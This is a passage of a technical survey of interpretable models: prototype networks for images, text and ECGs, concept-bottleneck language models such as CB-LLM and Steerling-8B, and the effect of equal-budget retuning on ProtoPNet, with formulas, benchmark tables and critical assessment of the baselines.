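ProtoTree, from 2021, replaces the linear head with a binary decision tree. Every branching point holds one prototype, and the similarity, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the probability of going right. The tree is "soft", meaning that an image follows all paths at once, each with its own probability. Each leaf holds a distribution over the classes, and the prediction averages these distributions:

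p(class) = Σ p(leaf | image) · p(class | leaf)

If an image matches the prototype at the top of the tree with 0.9 and the next one on the right with 0.2, the leaf reached by going right twice has a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Going right and then left gives 0.72, and the left side of the tree has a total weight of 0.1. A user can read the prediction as a series of questions, and the tree needs far fewer prototypes than a model with ten per class. But the most likely path here depends on the second prototype being absent, and ProtoPNet's third training stage is meant to remove this kind of negative reasoning.

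In PIP-Net, from 2023, each of the D numbers in a cell stands for one prototype, so there are no prototype vectors. A softmax across these numbers turns them into shares that add up to 1. With three prototypes and raw values of 4, 1 and 0, the shares are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. A cell therefore tends to belong to one prototype. Max pooling finds each prototype's highest share anywhere in the image, and the head computes a weighted sum of these shares for each class, with no negative weights.

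Training uses two altered copies of each image. An alignment loss trains the network to assign the same patch to the same prototype in both copies, so that a prototype does not depend on features such as the brightness of the photograph. Assigning every patch to one prototype would also satisfy this loss, so another loss requires every prototype to appear at least once in each batch. PIP-Net first trains the backbone with these two losses, without class labels, and then trains the whole network, adding the classification loss.

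To keep the scoring sheet short, PIP-Net transforms the class scores during training:

o = log((s · w)² + 1)

Here s is a prototype's score and w is its weight for the class. Raising s · w from 10 to 20 increases o only from 4.6 to 6.0, so large weights bring little benefit, and many weights end up at zero. PIP-Net has no prototype vectors, so it has no projection step. The user learns what a prototype stands for by looking at the patches that score highest for it.

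Soria and colleagues compared prototype models by how many prototype matches a user must know to determine the prediction. For each image, they list prototypes from the best match down, stopping when no other class could win even if every unlisted prototype matched as well as the last one listed. The table shows the average length of this list on CUB.

| Design | Similarity | Prototypes | CUB accuracy | Prototypes needed |
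|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Distance | One class each | 83.9% | 314 |
| TesNet | Cosine | One class each | 86.8% | 58 |
| ProtoPool | Distance, highest minus average | Shared | 82.5% | 67 |
| PIP-Net | Softmax within each cell | Shared | 82.7% | 18 |

ProtoPNet's usual explanation shows about ten prototypes, far too few to guarantee the prediction in this sense. The test uses the worst case for every prototype left off the list, so it overstates how many matter in practice. The counts also depend on the size of each model. ProtoPool's 67 prototypes are 30.5% of its pool, while TesNet's 58 are 2.9%. But PIP-Net's short list is to be expected, because most prototypes in its head have no weight for most classes.

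### Prototypes on transformer backbones

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a vector called a token. In every layer, the tokens exchange information through attention, and an additional class token collects information about the whole image. This design suits prototype models in that each patch token starts out representing a single patch. But after several layers, the token for a bird's beak may also carry information about its tail.

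ProtoPFormer, from 2022, adapts the prototype layer to this kind of backbone. It compares some prototypes with the class token, to represent the whole bird, and others with the patch tokens, to represent its parts. ProtoViT, from 2024, builds each prototype from several tokens, which need not form a rectangle, and projects it onto real training patches as ProtoPNet does. Both train the backbone along with the prototypes.

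*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracies on CUB by backbone, including ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional network, and DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer.

| Model | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | DeiT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.5% | 88.4% | 86.9% |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | – | – |
| PIP-Net | 82.0% | 84.3% | – |
| ProtoPFormer | – | – | 84.9% |
| ProtoViT | – | – | 85.4% |
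| ProtoQuant | 82.5% | 87.6% | 86.9% |

Switching from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-Tiny raises the ordinary network's accuracy by 3.9 points, which is more than the difference between most of the prototype designs within a column. ProtoViT (85.4%) and ProtoPool (85.5%) are almost equally accurate, but ProtoViT trails the ordinary network with the same backbone, while ProtoPool beats the one with its backbone. Models in the same column share a backbone but may not have had the same tuning budget.

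### Leaving the backbone frozen

Recent designs often leave the backbone unchanged, which saves computation and makes it easier to see what the prototype layer contributes. In the most direct version, the predictions do not change at all. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, start from a trained classifier with a linear head and split the weight vector v of each class into k parts:

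v = p̃₁ + p̃₂ + … + p̃_k

Because the classification head is linear, the parts' contributions add up exactly to the original class score. Tan and colleagues find candidate parts by factorising the features of the class's training images into non-negative components, which tend to correspond to regions such as a head or a wing. They scale these components to approximate v, then distribute the remainder among them so that each part's heat map changes as little as possible. Any k vectors that add up to v would give the same accuracy as the original model, so the unchanged accuracy is not evidence that the parts are good.

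ProtoQuant, the model in the last row of the table, learns its prototypes from the frozen features without labels. It keeps a codebook of vectors, about ten per class. Training assigns each cell's feature vector to the codebook vector with the highest cosine similarity, then moves that codebook vector closer to the feature vector. The head, much like PIP-Net's, applies a softmax over the similarities in each cell, then max pooling and a linear layer without negative weights.

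ProtoQuant came within one point of the ordinary network on ConvNeXt-Tiny and matched it on DeiT-Small. It also works on ImageNet, where prototype models have struggled. With a ResNet-50, it reached 77.9%, compared with 80.9% for the ordinary network.

These results need some qualification because ProtoQuant starts from a classifier already trained on the classes it will be tested on. Its frozen backbone for CUB had evidently already learned to tell the 200 species apart. The model also spreads its evidence over many prototypes. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten largest weights per class, accuracy on CUB fell from 87.8% to 67.2%. Further fine-tuning brought it back to 86.1%, the more relevant figure for anyone who wants to read the explanations.

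ProtoPNet's projection step sets each prototype to the features of a real training patch. Janusz and colleagues also describe their prototypes as grounded in the training data, but the guarantee is weaker, because a codebook vector moves towards the average of the features assigned to it and that average need not match any real patch.

Janusz and colleagues also compared the designs by "purity", which measures how consistently a prototype matches the same annotated body part. PIP-Net scored 0.93 on test images, ProtoQuant 0.47 and ProtoPNet 0.46. However, PIP-Net uses a finer grid of 28 by 28 cells. When they retrained it with 7 by 7 cells and updated only the last stage of its backbone, its purity fell to 0.34. Because they changed both the grid and the backbone training at once, the result does not show how much each contributes to PIP-Net's advantage.

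### Sets of vectors for irregular parts

*Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues, 2026) tells male from female gazelles in photographs from automatic field cameras. It uses a frozen DINOv3, a vision transformer that learned its features from unlabelled images. The main clues are the horns, neck and body build, which have irregular shapes and are often partly hidden.

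A prototype here is a set of 4 to 12 vectors with no fixed arrangement. To find these sets, the method keeps the 30% of tokens in each training image that receive the most attention from the class token. These tokens are mostly on the animal. The method groups similar ones, clusters the groups from all images, and takes the group nearest to each cluster centre as an initial prototype, which gives 96 prototypes. Training then adjusts their vectors.

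If each vector simply took its best match, two vectors meant for two horns could both match the clearer one. The method therefore matches all vectors of a set together and reduces a vector's claim to a token that others also match. Each vector also has a gate, which reduces its contribution if nothing in the image resembles it:

gate = σ((best similarity − α) / 0.1)

With a threshold α of 0.2, a vector keeps 95% of its weight if its best similarity is 0.5, and 27% if its best similarity is 0.1. The prototype's score is the average over all its vectors, including those with closed gates, so a hidden horn lowers the score but does not force a match with the background.

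| Model | Features | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-size PIP-Net (earlier work) | Its own backbone | 0.754 |
| Single-vector prototypes | Frozen DINOv3 | 0.838 |
| Set prototypes | Frozen DINOv3 | 0.878 |
| Linear probe | Frozen DINOv3 | 0.891 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for males and females. The set prototypes score far higher than the earlier model, but single-vector prototypes on DINOv3 already achieve about two thirds of that gain, so much of it probably comes from the features. The gain from sets over single vectors is also less certain than it looks, because the test set has only 240 images and the difference in accuracy amounts to about nine of them. Boneh Shitrit and colleagues used 96 prototypes in both models, so the set model had at least four times as many vectors. A single-vector model with the same total number of vectors would be a fairer comparison.

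Three of the prototypes responded to habitat, something the linear probe could not reveal. Habitat can correlate with sex because of where the cameras stand and how the animals behave. The researchers deleted these prototypes and retrained the head, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Learning prototypes before the task is known

ProtoSSL goes further and learns its prototypes before anyone has chosen the classes. Song and colleagues developed it mainly for electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. It learns 1,000 prototypes from unlabelled recordings. Each recording gets a list of its similarities to the prototypes, and training makes these lists more alike for recordings from the same patient and less alike for recordings from different patients. Another loss term keeps the prototypes apart.

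For a new task with labelled data, the method measures how well each prototype k separates recordings with label l from those without it:

Q_kl = (mean similarity with l − mean similarity without l) / √(average of the two variances)

A prototype whose similarity averages 0.8 when the label is present and 0.5 when it is absent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups, scores 1.5. An assignment algorithm then gives each label 14 prototypes to maximize the total score, without assigning any prototype to more than one label. As in ProtoPNet, the method then projects each label's prototypes onto training recordings that have that label. A logistic regression makes the prediction.

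Song and colleagues compared ProtoSSL with prototypes trained directly on each task's labels, and with prototypes pretrained on the same recordings as ProtoSSL but with 20 diagnostic labels. The table gives the AUC, averaged over labels, for two of the six ECG datasets.

| Training | Standard ECG diagnoses (PTB-XL) | Structural heart disease (EchoNext) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoSSL, frozen | 0.881 | 0.810 |
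| ProtoSSL, fine-tuned | 0.911 | 0.819 |
| Pretrained with labels, fine-tuned | 0.899 | 0.782 |
| Trained directly on the task | 0.900 | 0.805 |

The model pretrained with labels had the same additional recordings as ProtoSSL, so it serves as a control for the amount of data. On ordinary diagnoses, which resemble its pretraining labels, it did about as well as direct training, but it did worse on heart disease. More data alone therefore does not explain ProtoSSL's advantage. However, pretraining with labels did better than ProtoSSL on a dataset of environmental sounds, whose classes overlap with the pretraining labels, with 84.0% accuracy compared with 82.0%.

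Seven final-year medical students also rated the prototypes for 20 ECGs from PTB-XL that both models had classified correctly. They judged 91.4% of the frozen ProtoSSL model's prototypes to be good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4% for the directly trained model, although the directly trained model was more accurate on this dataset. The study is small, but training on labels may favour patterns that separate the classes over patterns that a clinician would call typical.

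### Attaching prototypes to named concepts

The prototypes in these designs have no names. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) combine the two families in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*. Their model, PGCM, predicts named concepts as a CBM does, but derives them from prototypes that a person can inspect.

A segmentation network first cuts the image into parts, such as the hair, skin, lips and nose of a face, and masks everything else. For each part, an encoder computes a vector z, and a softmax over its similarities to the m prototype vectors e gives the share of each prototype:

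qⱼ = exp(sim(z, eⱼ)) / Σ exp(sim(z, eᵢ))

Every prototype has a row in a "concept alignment table". The row contains a picture of the prototype and a probability πⱼ for each concept. The model predicts a concept from the weighted average of these probabilities:

p(concept) = Σ qⱼ πⱼ

Suppose a patch of hair matches one prototype with a share of 0.7 and another with 0.3, and the table gives "blond hair" a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The combined probability is 0.7(0.9) + 0.3(0.2) = 0.69. The model rounds this to 1 and passes only the rounded concepts to the head.

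PGCM decodes each prototype's vector into a picture, encodes the picture again and uses only the resulting vector. Otherwise, the prototype's vector could hold information that the picture does not show, and the picture would be of little use. Halfway through training, PGCM also replaces every prototype with the most similar real image part. This serves the same purpose as ProtoPNet's projection, but the prototype is now an image part rather than a feature vector whose location in the image has to be estimated.

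A user can check a concept by looking at all the prototypes marked in the table as having it. If only prototypes 1 and 2 are marked "red", then "red" in effect means "looks like 1 or looks like 2". The encoder still determines what counts as looking alike, and its measure of similarity may differ from a person's.

The user can also correct the table. Colamonaco and colleagues tested this on pairs of coloured handwritten digits, which the model had to add. They mislabelled 30% of the 3s in the training data as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s, so the model learned some mislabelled prototypes. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. An ordinary CBM has no comparable list of errors to fix. But spotting a mislabelled 3 takes little expertise, so the test does not show how well people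 would find errors in medical images or photos of birds.

| Model | Digits: concepts | Digits: task | Faces: concepts | Faces: task | CUB: concepts | CUB: task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | 99.2% | – | 84.7% | – | 64.5% |
| CBM | 99.2% | 99.6% | 81.3% | 84.0% | 89.9% | 63.6% |
| PGCM | 99.2% | 99.7% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 90.0% | 63.4% |

The concept figures are balanced accuracies, which give the presence and absence of a concept equal weight. PGCM matched the CBM on digits and birds, but its concept accuracy was 2.8 points lower on faces, where 120 prototypes may be too few for the variety of hair and skin. More prototypes would probably help, but the table would take longer to check.

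Prototypes also allow a user's correction to one concept to update the others, because PGCM can exclude every prototype that conflicts with it. On CUB, this raised accuracy much faster than correcting concepts one at a time. On face images, where the concepts depend less on one another, correcting them one at a time worked better.

The CUB results provide little evidence about grounding, however. Colamonaco and colleagues skipped the segmentation there and treated the whole photograph as one part. They also trained all the models on feature vectors from a ResNet-18 that had already learned the species and concepts, so PGCM reconstructed those vectors instead of images. Because PGCM had 350 prototypes for 200 species and CUB's concept labels are species-level, it could do well by recognising the species without locating a beak or a wing.

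## Concept layers and prototypes in language models

Concept layers and prototype layers also work on text. The backbone is then a language model, which splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns them into vectors. The fairest baseline is the same pretrained model, trained on the same data with the same amount of compute but without the interpretable layer. Comparisons with other language models are harder to interpret, because those models usually differ in training data and compute as well.

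### Classifying text through named concepts

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, adapted the label-free method to text. They turn a pretrained language model into a concept model, which they call a CB-LLM, in five steps:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews.
2. A sentence-embedding model E, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, scores every training text x for every concept c as E(c) · E(x).
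3. A correction sets a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept comes from another class's list.
4. Training adjusts the backbone and a new concept layer so that the layer's outputs follow the corrected scores, using the label-free model's "cos cubed" similarity.
5. A sparse linear head learns to predict the class from the concept scores, after negative scores have become zero.

The researchers tested the method on film reviews (SST2), Yelp reviews, news articles in four categories (AG News) and encyclopedia entries in 14 categories (DBpedia), with 208 to 476 concepts per dataset. The backbone was RoBERTa-base.

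| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| CB-LLM | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| CB-LLM without the correction | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| Earlier concept models | 92.7% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 98.4% |

The model in the first row is close to a fair baseline because it uses the same pretrained model and training texts as CB-LLM and takes about as long to train. CB-LLM scores within 0.6 points of it on every dataset.

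But it does so only with the correction in step 3, which uses the class label. Suppose a positive review praises the food but calls it overpriced. The correction sets the review's training score for "overpriced" to zero, because that concept is on the list for negative reviews. This makes the scores predict the class better but describe the text less accurately. VLG-CBM has the same problem with images, and the random-word test that De Santis and colleagues used on it would be informative here too.

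The last row combines two earlier designs in which a language model judges every concept in every text. On DBpedia, that would take more than 266 million queries, so Sun and colleagues had Llama3-8B label only 1,000 texts per dataset, while CB-LLM learned from up to 560,000. Even so, the earlier approach was more accurate than the uncorrected CB-LLM on three of the four datasets, although they describe the uncorrected version as significantly better.

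Crowdworkers also rated how well each concept's name fitted the texts that scored highest for it. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 out of 5, and the earlier approach averaged 2.75. This is evidence that the highest scores are meaningful, but the ratings do not test whether the model misses a concept in texts from other classes, where the correction introduces errors.

A user can remove a concept by deleting its weights in the head. When Sun and colleagues removed "overpriced" from the Yelp model, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of these reviews as complaining about prices. Interpreting that figure also requires knowing the share of price complaints among negative reviews whose prediction stayed the same.

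### Generating text with a concept layer

A short list of concepts can determine whether a review is positive, but it isn't enough to predict the next word. For text generation, Sun and colleagues therefore add a layer of unnamed units alongside the concept layer. A linear head uses the outputs of both layers to score every possible next token. The unnamed units are a side channel, and the head could compute the scores from them alone.

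To prevent this, the researchers train a linear classifier to recognise the concept from the unnamed units, and at the same time train those units to make it fail. If the classifier gives concept k the probability pₖ, the units minimise:

L = Σ pₖ log pₖ

With four concepts, this loss is 0 when the classifier is certain and −1.39 when it gives each concept a probability of 25%. Minimising it therefore removes the information the classifier needs. Information that a linear classifier cannot detect may survive, but the head is also linear and could not easily use it.

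The backbone was Llama3-8B, and the concepts were the datasets' class labels, so there were between 2 and 14 of them. To test steering, Sun and colleagues set one concept's score to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100 tokens without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class. They also measured perplexity, which is high when a standard Llama3-8B assigns the text a low probability.

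| Measure | Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | CB-LLM | 96.4% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuned Llama3 | 96.9% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| Successful steering | CB-LLM | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| | CB-LLM without adversarial training | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Perplexity | CB-LLM | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuned Llama3 | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

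The adversarial training clearly matters. Sun and colleagues describe steering without it as close to random, which is accurate for SST2 but understates the result for DBpedia, where guessing among 14 classes would succeed about 7% of the time.

The CB-LLM paper describes the perplexities as similar because incoherent text can reach about 500. On Yelp, however, CB-LLM's perplexity is about twice the baseline's. The steering test also lacks a baseline. The paper's table marks the ordinary model as not steerable, but one could ask a language model to write about sport, so the experiment doesn't show whether a concept layer works better than a prompt.

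In a further test, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot with four named units. Two detect whether a request is harmless or harmful, and the other two make the answer harmless or toxic. Detection was 99.96% accurate and steering succeeded 91% of the time. Anyone with access to the units can also use them to make the chatbot give toxic answers.

### A language model trained with concepts from the start

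CB-LLM adds concepts to a language model after its general training. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, instead train the backbone and the concept layer together from the beginning. Their company, Guide Labs, announced the resulting model in *Steerling-8B* (2026). It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Unlike most language models, it is a diffusion model, which learns by restoring hidden tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within each block in any order.

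A longer report, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains where the concepts come from. An automatic annotator labelled about 11 billion passages with concepts from a list of 33,732. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so training uses the probability that at least one token t expresses it:

p = 1 − Π(1 − kₜ)

If the scores for three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the passage gets 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.

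Every named concept i also has a learned vector Kᵢ. For each token, the model splits the backbone's output h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ, is the sum of the named concepts' vectors, weighted by their scores. The second is a similar sum over 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels. The third, the residual ε, is the remainder. The head is linear, so each possible next token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

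The concept layer is not a strict bottleneck, because its parts always add up to h and the head receives the same vector as it would without the layer. The sum would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless, so the layer's interpretability depends on how much the named concepts contribute. Several training losses push information out of the residual, and training also drops the residual at random so that the head cannot depend on it.

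For a token with output weights W, Guide Labs measures the concepts' share as:

share = (|k̂·W| + |û·W|) / (|k̂·W| + |û·W| + |ε·W|)

The average for the finished model was 87.6%, but this figure combines the named and unnamed concepts, so it is only an upper limit for the named ones. The measure also doesn't account for cancellation. If the named concepts, unnamed concepts and residual contribute 5, −5 and 1 to a token's score, the concepts' share is 91%, even though they cancel out and the net score comes entirely from the residual.

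People have to name the unlabelled concepts afterwards by looking at the tokens each one favours. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists examples such as British spelling and broken text encoding. Most of the unlabelled concepts scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on the company's measure of coherence, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the labelled ones. However, a language model rated both groups about equally clear.

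The evidence on the residual is mixed. Guide Labs reports that removing it from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when the company trained smaller models without a residual, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, levelled off at about 31%, versus 36% with one. The company therefore kept the residual. Ismail and colleagues had reported almost no loss of accuracy for the 2025 design, which had no residual.

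### What the benchmarks compare

Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with older open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. The last column below excludes one of them, GSM8K, which consists of school-level maths problems.

| Model | Average of seven | GSM8K | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 44.4% | 52.9% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 13.1% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 17.4% | 54.6% |
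| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 48.7% | 61.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 67.5% | 67.3% |

Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, where a final training stage with more maths and code raised its score from 14.0% to 44.4%. The lead therefore reflects the choice of data more than the concept layer. All the rival models used at least twice as much compute, so the table does not show that concepts made Steerling-8B worse than LLaMA3 or OLMo 2 either.

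The fairer test compares smaller models that Guide Labs trained with and without the concept layer, using the same backbones, data and optimiser. The company concludes that the layer lowers performance by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. However, training the largest of these models took about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and training Steerling-8B took roughly 250 times as many.

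Extrapolating across that range is risky because the concept list has the same length in every model. It makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% at 8 billion parameters. This handicaps the small concept models and makes their improvement with scale look steeper. For conventional models, which predict one token at a time, the fitted curves level off at a loss of 1.19 with concepts and 1.86 without. Taken literally, the curves imply that adding concepts would improve very large models, which is a reason to distrust them as a measure of how much concepts worsen the loss.

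These baselines also learned without the concept labels. A control like Koh and colleagues' ordinary network with an added concept loss would separate any drop in performance caused by the concept layer from the benefit of the extra labels.

Guide Labs compared steering with a prompting baseline. It steered the model by adding a concept's vector to the backbone's hidden states, rather than by changing the concept score itself. A language model rated the generated texts from 0 to 2 on how strongly they expressed the concept and, separately, on how well they read. The final column is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either one is low.

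| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, before the final training stage | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before the final training stage | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the final training stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the text was noticeably worse. Even after the final stage, which included training on steered examples, steering's combined score only matched prompting's score from before that stage.

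### Prototypes for text

Prototype models for text compare an input with learned examples, much as ProtoPNet compares image patches. *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (2024) presents ProtoLens, which uses an encoder such as BERT to turn text into vectors. For each prototype, ProtoLens extracts the most relevant spans of the input, so the user sees a phrase and not just a whole document. During training, it also aligns the prototypes with representative training texts, which serves a similar purpose to ProtoPNet's projection step.

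Wen, Tan and Weber (2024), in *GAProtoNet*, use attention to decide which prototypes matter. Each prototype pⱼ gets a weight αⱼ for the input, and the model bases its decision on the weighted sum:

r = Σ αⱼpⱼ

If three prototypes get weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the explanation mainly shows the first. The model uses several sets of weights in parallel, so it can use different prototypes for different reasons on the same input.

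Published accuracies for such models depend heavily on the encoder. *ProtoSiTex* (2025) reports that ProtoryNet, an earlier prototype model, reaches 88.2% accuracy on film reviews, compared with 92.6% for BERT and 87.0% for a network built on older word vectors. Comparing these figures isolates the effect of the prototypes only if the models share an encoder.

*ProtoSemImage* (2026) includes a control that measures the effects of compression and prototype matching separately. The model compresses a document's sentences into the colours of an image, then classifies the document by its distance to prototype images. On a task with 20 topics, compression lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier from 54.8% to 44.5%. Matching the same compressed representation to prototypes gave 17.8%, so most of the loss came from the matching. The paper also compares image prototypes with ordinary vector prototypes,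 keeping everything else the same. On its main task, image prototypes averaged 35.4% over three runs and vector prototypes averaged 27.8%, with the image version ahead in every run. Both are still far less accurate than a linear classifier can be on this kind of input.

Prototypes can also predict the next token. In *PRISM*, Ley and Adebayo (2025) trained language models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters in which each prototype represents a cluster of similar training examples. They report that validation loss and benchmark results stay within 5% of those of the same models without prototypes. A 5% difference in loss is considerable, since making it up would take more than twice the compute under Guide Labs' fit for conventional models, in which loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.06.

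## Retuning prototype models under one budget

Prototype models have become more accurate since ProtoPNet, but new designs usually changed several things at once: the prototype layer, the similarity measure, the training settings and sometimes the pretraining. Willard and colleagues asked whether the later designs were better or only better tuned. They rebuilt ProtoPNet and one of its successors, Deformable ProtoPNet, in a single codebase, ProtoPNeXt, and gave every version the same computing time for tuning.

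With cosine similarity and tuning, the original ProtoPNet reached 87.0% on CUB with a ResNet-50. Earlier results with that backbone were 81.1% for ProtoPNet and 86.4% for Deformable ProtoPNet. Much of the gain over the earlier ProtoPNet result seems to come from the similarity measure. The 0.6-point lead over Deformable ProtoPNet depends on choosing the model by its accuracy on the test images.

### One codebase, one search

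Willard and colleagues compared three prototype layers: ProtoPNet's original layer, which measures similarity by distance; the same layer with cosine similarity; and a deformable layer with cosine similarity. They combined each layer with six backbones and trained the models on uncropped CUB photographs. They tuned each of the 18 combinations for three days with four models training in parallel, a total of 12 days of computing per combination.

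They used a Bayesian search, which uses the runs so far to estimate how accuracy depends on the settings, then picks promising ones to try next. The search varied the learning rates, the loss weights, the length of the training phases, the layers between backbone and prototypes, and the number of prototypes per species (1 to 16). The deformable layer had four more settings, including the size of each prototype.

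ProtoPNeXt also uses a new rule for ending a run. Training usually stops once validation accuracy no longer improves, but projecting prototypes onto real patches can lower accuracy early in training, so the usual rule might end the run too soon. ProtoPNeXt instead checks accuracy just before and just after each projection, and stops when three projections in a row bring no improvement at either point.

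### What made the difference

On all six backbones, the cosine models were more accurate than the distance-based ones, both in general and at their best. Even the first cosine models in each search beat the best distance-based model found in the full 12 days, so tuning alone did not make up for using distance instead of cosine similarity. Cosine ProtoPNet levelled off within 100 of its 288 GPU-hours on every backbone, so a smaller budget would have given much the same result.

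Willard and colleagues list the same search ranges for all versions. Distance-based similarities can reach about 9, while cosine similarities never exceed 1, so the same learning rates and loss weights may not suit both equally. Their tables also omit the accuracies of the distance-based models, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

A plausible reason distance does worse is that distances become less informative in spaces with many dimensions, because all points end up far apart (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2024, *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning*). About half of the 14 prototype models the paper lists use distance, so the choice affects many published comparisons.

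The next table shows the retuned models alongside earlier results from *Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021). "Rigid" means without deformation. For the retuned models, the table gives the highest test accuracy from each search.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet, 2021 retraining | Deformable ProtoPNet, rigid | Deformable ProtoPNet | Retuned cosine ProtoPNet | Retuned deformable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
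| VGG-16 | 70.3% | 76.0% | 75.7% | 74.7% | 75.1% |
| VGG-19 | 72.6% | 76.1% | 76.0% | 74.9% | 75.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 72.4% | 76.8% | 76.8% | 75.3% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.1% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 87.0% | 86.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.0% | 78.9% | 79.0% | 77.6% | 77.0% |
| DenseNet-161 | 75.4% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 80.9% | 79.9% |

The retuned ProtoPNet beats the 2021 retraining on every backbone, by 2.3 to 5.9 points, but beats Deformable ProtoPNet only on ResNet-50. Willard and colleagues report the best accuracy on two of the six backbones, but their main table contains two copying errors. It swaps the VGG and DenseNet headings, and its row for Deformable ProtoPNet repeats the scores of the rigid version. The correct figure for comparison on DenseNet-161 is 81.2%, so their 80.9% is not the best.

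Deformation made little difference to the accuracy of the models in the table. After retuning, the rigid version was more accurate on four backbones and the deformable version on two, never by more than one point. The equal budget may have disadvantaged the deformable version, which had more settings to tune and took longer to reach its best accuracy. The deformable version lost slightly less accuracy between the validation and test images, 0.9 points on average compared with 1.3 for the rigid version. Donnelly and Barnett, who worked on the deformable design, also co-authored the 2024 study, so the comparison did not come from a rival team.

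The 2021 results already suggested that deformation was not the source of the gain, because the rigid version reached the same 86.4% on ResNet-50. Deformation helped more when prototypes had 3 by 3 parts, adding 5.9 points on VGG-16 and 4.3 on VGG-19, but those models were still less accurate than the rigid 2 by 2 models in the table. On ResNet-50, Donnelly and colleagues also switched two training losses on and off. One keeps the parts of prototypes distinct, and the other makes training harder by exaggerating an image's similarity to prototypes of the wrong species. Accuracy stayed between 85.2% and 86.4% throughout, at least four points above ProtoPNet.

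The cause must therefore be something all these versions shared. They used cosine similarity, built each prototype from several parts, and compared it with a finer grid of 14 by 14 cells. The retuned ProtoPNet did as well with single-cell prototypes on a 7-by-7 grid, so the multi-part prototypes and the finer grid were not necessary. The most likely causes are therefore cosine similarity and the training settings.

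### Models chosen on the test images

The retuned ProtoPNet's score drops from 87.0% to 86.4% if the reported model is chosen using validation images instead of test images. Across both cosine layers and all six backbones, choosing on the test images raised scores by 0.2 to 2.1 points, with an average of 1.1.

The extra accuracy comes partly from luck. If many models are about equally good, the one that scores highest on a particular set of images probably suits those images by chance. On CUB's 5,794 test images, a 0.6-point lead is about 35 images, and the measured accuracy of a model with a true accuracy of 86.4% would have a standard error of about 0.45 points.

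Willard and colleagues offer the 87.0% for comparison with earlier papers that had no validation set. But a long search produces many models, so selecting the best one on the test images probably raises the reported accuracy more than selecting among a few checkpoints from one run. The 86.4% is slightly disadvantaged because holding out a validation set left those models with 10% fewer training images. The retuned ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet therefore seem about equally accurate on this backbone. The validation-selected model's 5.3-point lead over the older ProtoPNet is too large for checkpoint selection to explain.

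### Unequal pretraining

The ResNet-50 results are much higher than the others in the table, and the likely reason is pretraining. Both studies used a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, while the other backbones had learned from ImageNet. Donnelly and colleagues' results for three sizes of ResNet show the effect:

| Model | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.0% | 78.7% | 79.2% |
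| ProtoPNet | 72.4% | 81.1% | 74.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 76.8% | 86.4% | 79.6% |

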